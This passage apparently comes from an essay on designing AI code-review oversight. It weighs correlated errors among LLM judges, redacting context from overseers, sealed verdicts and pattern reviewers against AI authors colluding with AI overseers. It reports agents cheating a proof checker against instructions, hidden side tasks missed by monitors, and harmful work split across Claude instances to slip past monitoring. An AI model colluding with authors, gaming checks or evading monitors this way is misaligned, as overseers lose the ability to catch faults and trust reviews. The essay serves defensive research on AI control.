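Newer work finds a similar overlap among judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such failure would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. By the formula for equally correlated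 votes, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

Some of Kohli's items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may be a reasonable minority opinion. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

### Shared mistakes and intent

None of these figures measures willingness to collude. The models answered questions or graded answers, and were not rewarded for matching another model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates, and lists several innocent causes. The models may have learned the same things from similar text, the questions may bias answers in one direction, or the answer key may be wrong. An audit flagged possible answer-key errors in 5.5% of the items, but removing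 those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain the overlap either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, and the correlation between the models' forecasting errors barely changed.

Correlated mistakes show that separately trained models can acquire the same habits, which makes it more plausible that they share an inclination to go along with an author. The company can estimate c for blind spots by planting faults, but that estimate is weak evidence about c for collusion, especially if overseers would treat a fault planted by an engineer differently from one introduced by an AI author.

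### Mixing models

Using overseers from different developers makes shared mistakes and other shared habits less likely. It also weakens the copy argument, which fails once r drops below the threshold. It probably helps less with focal points, because developers train on much of the same public text, and a choice that stands out in that text may stand out to all their models.

Chen found that when models were of similar quality, a vote among different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among repeated answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models, compared with 0.80 across the repeated answers. On a mathematics test, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. When the models differed in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model alone, because weaker models outvoted it.

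An oversight panel can let any one objection stop a change instead of taking a majority vote, so that a single overseer that sees the fault is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models chose the right answer 84.3% of the time and the best single model scored 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Majority-vote results therefore understate what a mixed panel can catch when each overseer has a veto. They also leave out the extra objections to sound work that come with a veto.

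Buying from several developers changes the correlation less than one might hope.

| Study | Correlation within a model family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* (2026), questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The 15 small models in the estimation study showed no clear difference between families. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (correlation 0.60), which come from rival developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left a panel equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

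Shared text is probably not the only cause of correlated mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly in models with additional training to follow instructions, and that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model different. In Kohli's experiment, asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

People offer more independence than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human judgements of the same items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models, although the estimate treats all the people as interchangeable. An engineer who reads a random sample of changes may therefore add more independence than a tenth model would. For the remaining places, the company should choose models by how rarely they all miss the same planted fault, because who developed them is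 a poor guide to that.

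## What an overseer loses when it knows less

An honest overseer has to work under the same restrictions as a colluding one. Suppose an author disables a test and says it is out of date. An overseer familiar with the project might know that the test protects the payment system. An overseer that remembered earlier reviews might notice that the author has disabled four tests this month. If another overseer had already seen through the explanation, it could have warned the rest. A fresh, isolated instance has none of these advantages and may approve the change in good faith.

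### Judging one case with fewer facts

Researchers have measured this loss mainly for the author's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works through a task. The company has good reasons to withhold this text, since it can run to many pages and could contain a message to the overseer. But it may also show a purpose that the finished work doesn't.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors that see only an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning. Access to the reasoning helped when an agent openly mentioned a hidden side task there that had left no trace in its actions. The researchers still used action-only monitors in their main setting, because reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what the model is doing.

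Developers now publish similar comparisons. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes how OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model with three monitors. One sees the inputs and reasoning, another sees the inputs, outputs and tool use, and the third sees the full context. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) call the improvement from reading the reasoning *uplift*. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report some version of it, but use different tasks and measures, so their figures can't be compared.

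A small uplift can mean that monitors have become better at reading actions, or that the reasoning no longer reveals much. The second seems to be a growing problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that even the full-context results were significantly lower for Astra at most output lengths. When reasoning reveals little, a company loses less by withholding it, but an overseer that can read everything also catches less than it used to.

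*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) shows how much the loss depends on the task. The study used small models that pass each piece of text through the same layers several times, which lets the model do more of its work before writing anything. In some tasks, the prompt contained the right answer, presented as the user's guess, and the monitor had to say whether the model had relied on it.

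The score, capped at 100%, is the share of successes that the monitor flags divided by the smallest share that the hint could have caused. If the hint raises a model's success rate from 20% to 80%, it caused at least three quarters of the successes. A monitor that flags 45% of those successes therefore scores 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

When Wang and colleagues told a model with 1.4 billion parameters to conceal the hint, monitors reading its reasoning scored 77.9% on logic problems at the usual four passes and 41.8% at eight. On three other tasks, where the model had to take an extra condition into account, more passes hardly changed the scores of monitors that read the reasoning but significantly lowered the scores of monitors that saw only the actions. An overseer without the reasoning would have lost more on those three tasks than on the logic problems, where the reasoning had become less useful.

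Some of the missing help can come from a source other than the author. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave monitors hints from a separate analysis of what the agent had done. The hints corrected 24% of the cases in which a monitor had missed the harmful behaviour, 23.1% of those in which it had explained the behaviour away, and 31.6% of those in which its suspicion score was wrong. The code-review company could likewise have a program list the tests that a change disables and the parts of the system that depend on them. The overseer would then learn why a disabled test matters without learning who disabled it or reading the author's account.

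### What newly appointed auditors miss

Audit firms have decades of experience replacing reviewers. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years. Regulators hope the newcomer will look at the accounts afresh, but the newcomer also has to learn how the client works.

The evidence is mixed on which effect is larger. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* found lower reporting quality in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two, especially at larger clients. Another American study, reported by CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, found some evidence that serious misstatements are more likely in the first year or years after a mandatory change of partner.

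The most detailed evidence points the other way. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential records from the American audit regulator covering more than 3,300 clients of six large firms. On average, they found no decline in audit quality as a partner's tenure lengthened and little benefit from a fresh look. Clients did announce more corrections to their accounts in a new partner's first two years. That might count in the new partner's favour, since a correction can concern a mistake the previous partner missed.

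Audit firms seem to have maintained this stability by doing extra work. Total hours jumped in a new partner's first year and then fell back. The pattern was different at large clients, which suggests that the incoming partner had started learning before the handover by shadowing the outgoing one. Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, as one would hope from a fresh look, but the regulator was also more likely to find fault with their audits.

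Time to learn appears to matter a lot. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* found that companies that hired a new auditor before the end of the third quarter had audits as good as those of companies that kept their old one. Companies that hired one in the fourth quarter or later were more likely to misstate their accounts.

A fresh overseer is always like an auditor in the first year with a client, because the company deletes it before it can build up knowledge of the project. It reads much faster than an auditor, so a good handover file could make up for some of the missing knowledge. Engineers should write that file, since notes from earlier overseers would bring back the shared history.

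### Patterns across cases

An overseer can learn about the project from a handover file, but not that the change it is reviewing is the tenth of its kind. Suppose authors normally disable one test per 500 changes, and one author has disabled ten in its last 500. The chance of disabling ten or more by luck is less than one in a million. But ten different overseers may each have seen only one of the disabled tests, with a plausible explanation.

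An author can also divide harmful work into pieces that look harmless. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses a hacking group that did this in a spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Different instances of Claude carried out the pieces, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect their combined effect. Anderson concludes that safety checks on individual agents often don't carry over to groups.

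OpenAI has moved towards giving its safeguards more memory. Its tests for Astra include conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention usually becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. The company also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. An overseer that starts every case with an empty context can't combine signs this way, even if it judges each case perfectly.

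### Warnings between overseers

Isolation also prevents an overseer that discovers a new trick from warning the others. Suppose an author tries the same trick in 20 changes, and each overseer has a 30% chance of catching it. If the overseers can't share what they know, about 14 of the changes get through on average. If the first overseer to catch the trick could immediately warn all the others, only about 2.3 would get through on average before the warning (0.7/0.3).

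*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems. The experiment has become an argument for letting agents talk. Clark and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* both describe the paper. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions forbade cheating and said that cheaters would receive no credit. After one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, the agents fell into four groups.

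| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

The trick spread mainly through the shared library, which automatically added every accepted proof. Agents could see there that nobody had punished the cheats, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. Competition added to the pressure to cheat, because each problem closed as soon as one agent solved it, and honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on.

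The library also let agents discover the cheating. One agent examined the accepted proofs, worked out what had happened and wrote to three others. Another used its own test file to confirm the flaw, refused to exploit it, posted a public warning and filed a report. Others stopped working in protest or asked the organisers to cancel the false results. None of this stopped the cheating, because no agent could remove a false proof or formally dispute one, and nobody read the reports until the run was over.

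The DeepMind researchers conclude that developers should give agents open communication channels that people and other agents can audit. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, which emphasises common rules, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and letting participants help make the rules. They also argue that developers would keep falling behind if they repaired the checker after each new trick. The Next Web adds that agents without an official channel may build their own, as OpenAI's agents did, and that cutting off communication in this case would only have removed the audit.

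That last claim is too strong, because the first agent found the flaw by itself and isolation wouldn't have stopped it from cheating. But without the library and, later, private messages, every other agent would have had to find the flaw itself. Warnings spread through the same channels as the trick, but the trick spread faster because copying a proof takes less effort than showing that it is false. There is also no guarantee that an agent will report wrongdoing. Anderson notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the OpenAI group that attacked Hugging Face.

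The experiment's agents were also competing authors, so it is weak evidence of how overseers would use an open channel. The case for auditing still seems sound, and the company can get much of the benefit without letting overseers talk to each other. Each overseer can send reports that only engineers read, and the engineers can add a warning in their own words to every overseer's instructions. In the earlier example, if somebody reads the reports and the process takes as long as five further reviews, another 3.5 bad changes get through on average, for a total of about 6 instead of 14.

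### When redaction is worth the loss

The company now has to weigh fewer colluding overseers against less capable honest ones. Let *c* be the share of reviews in which the overseer colludes, and *d* the probability that an overseer that isn't colluding finds a fault. The share of bad work caught is

(1 − c) × d.

If redaction cuts collusion from 30% to 5% but also lowers detection by overseers that don't collude from 80% to 65%, the overall detection rate rises from 56% (0.70 × 0.80) to about 62% (0.95 × 0.65). If collusion was only 10% to begin with, redaction that cuts it to the same 5% lowers the overall rate from 72% (0.90 × 0.80) to about 62%.

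The two policies catch the same share of bad work when (1 − c) × 0.80 = 0.6175, which gives a starting collusion rate of about 23%. Redaction helps above that rate and does harm below it. Even if redaction ended collusion completely, the overseer would catch only 65% of the bad work, so redaction would be worthwhile only if collusion had started above 19%.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The break-even point depends heavily on how much detection suffers, so it differs from one redaction to another.

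| Detection after redaction (80% before) | Starting collusion rate above which redaction helps, if 5% remains |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 65% | 23% |
| 60% | 29% |

Deleting the author's name belongs in the first row, because an overseer can find a bug just as well without it. Withholding the author's explanation or the history of the code could put the company in one of the lower rows.

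The formula treats all faults as equally harmful, which favours open review. When collusion starts at 10%, redaction prevents 5 deliberate approvals per 100 faults and adds about 15 honest misses. This is worthwhile only if a fault approved through collusion does at least three times as much harm as one missed honestly. That is possible, since a colluding author can choose which fault to slip in.

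Engineers can estimate the detection rates by planting faults, but they learn little about collusion this way, and nobody can yet measure the collusion rate well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, still lists tools for detecting collusion and for deciding what to reveal to which agents as work it would like to fund. A company that can't say whether its collusion rate is 10% or 30% should start with the redactions that barely reduce detection.

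### A sealed verdict before the facts

The company can also avoid part of the choice by controlling when the overseer learns something. Forensic laboratories face a similar problem, because a fingerprint examiner who has seen photographs of a murder victim may unconsciously accept a weaker match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that some laboratories therefore withhold anything the examiner doesn't need for the comparison. Critics reply that context makes decisions more accurate. The article cites an analysis by Bill Thompson showing that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches.

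That answer doesn't help with information that is both relevant and biasing. For this, forensic scientists developed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner studies the evidence before seeing material about the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should examine the questioned document before looking at the suspect's handwriting. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this approach after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, partly through circular reasoning. An expanded version of the method ranks the remaining information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

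A code review could follow the same order.

1. The overseer reads the redacted change and the test results, then gives a verdict with reasons.
2. A program seals that verdict, so that nobody can alter it.
3. The program discloses more, beginning with the project's history and ending with the author's explanation and identity.
4. The overseer gives a second verdict. An objection in either round stops the change until an engineer has looked at it.

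The seal matters because people revise their judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Showing people the evidence first may not prevent this. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged how people with a single gunshot wound had died. They changed conclusions based on the autopsy to fit the other information, whichever they saw first. Some of those changes may have been right, since the autopsy contributed relatively little in such cases. A sealed verdict at least lets an engineer see what changed and which fact came in between.

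In the earlier illustration, this design does better than either open or redacted review, assuming that an overseer that colludes when blind also colludes when informed, and that an honest second reading finds everything the first one found. If 30% of informed overseers collude, 70 of every 100 faults go to overseers that never collude, which catch 56 of them. Another 25 go to overseers that collude only when informed, and their sealed verdicts catch 16. The remaining 5 go to overseers that collude either way, and get through.

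| Share of bad work caught | Collusion starts at 30% | Collusion starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Open review | 56% | 72% |
| Redacted review | 62% | 62% |
| Sealed verdict, then disclosure | 72% | 75% |

This design requires a second reading of every change and leads to more objections to sound work. It also has a weakness that the table leaves out. An overseer that expects to learn the author's identity later can approve everything in the first round, then decide whether to help the author once it learns who that is. The company can prevent this by giving the second reading to a different instance, so that the first has only one chance to object.

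### Separate reviewers for cases and patterns

Two readings of a single change still can't reveal a pattern across hundreds. The company also needs a pattern reviewer, an overseer that knows who wrote each change and when. It leaves the blind case reviewers to decide whether each change can go ahead. It reads the log of past changes and verdicts, looks for authors that disable too many tests or overseers that approve too much, and reports to engineers.

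*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a reason for dividing the work this way. It describes each monitor by the pairs of situations it can tell apart, and proves that another monitor adds something only if it can tell apart a pair that the existing ones can't. A second blind reviewer that draws the same distinctions as the first therefore adds nothing, however carefully it works. The pattern reviewer can distinguish an author that disabled one test from one that disabled ten, even if it understands each change less well than the case reviewers do.

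The same theory supports giving reviewers different sources. An author that controls one source, such as its own explanation, can use it to hide only what no other source shows. This holds as long as the other sources are intact and somebody checks them against each other. The company could let one overseer read the code, another the author's reasoning and a third the system logs, and leave the comparison to a program or an engineer.

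The pattern reviewer knows everything that the company hides from the others, so an author would gain the most from colluding with it. It should run on a different model and have no way to send anything to authors or case reviewers. Authors could still hide a message to it in the text it reads. Many patterns can be found from counts, dates and verdicts alone, so an ordinary program that flags unusual numbers can do much of the checking without reading any text.
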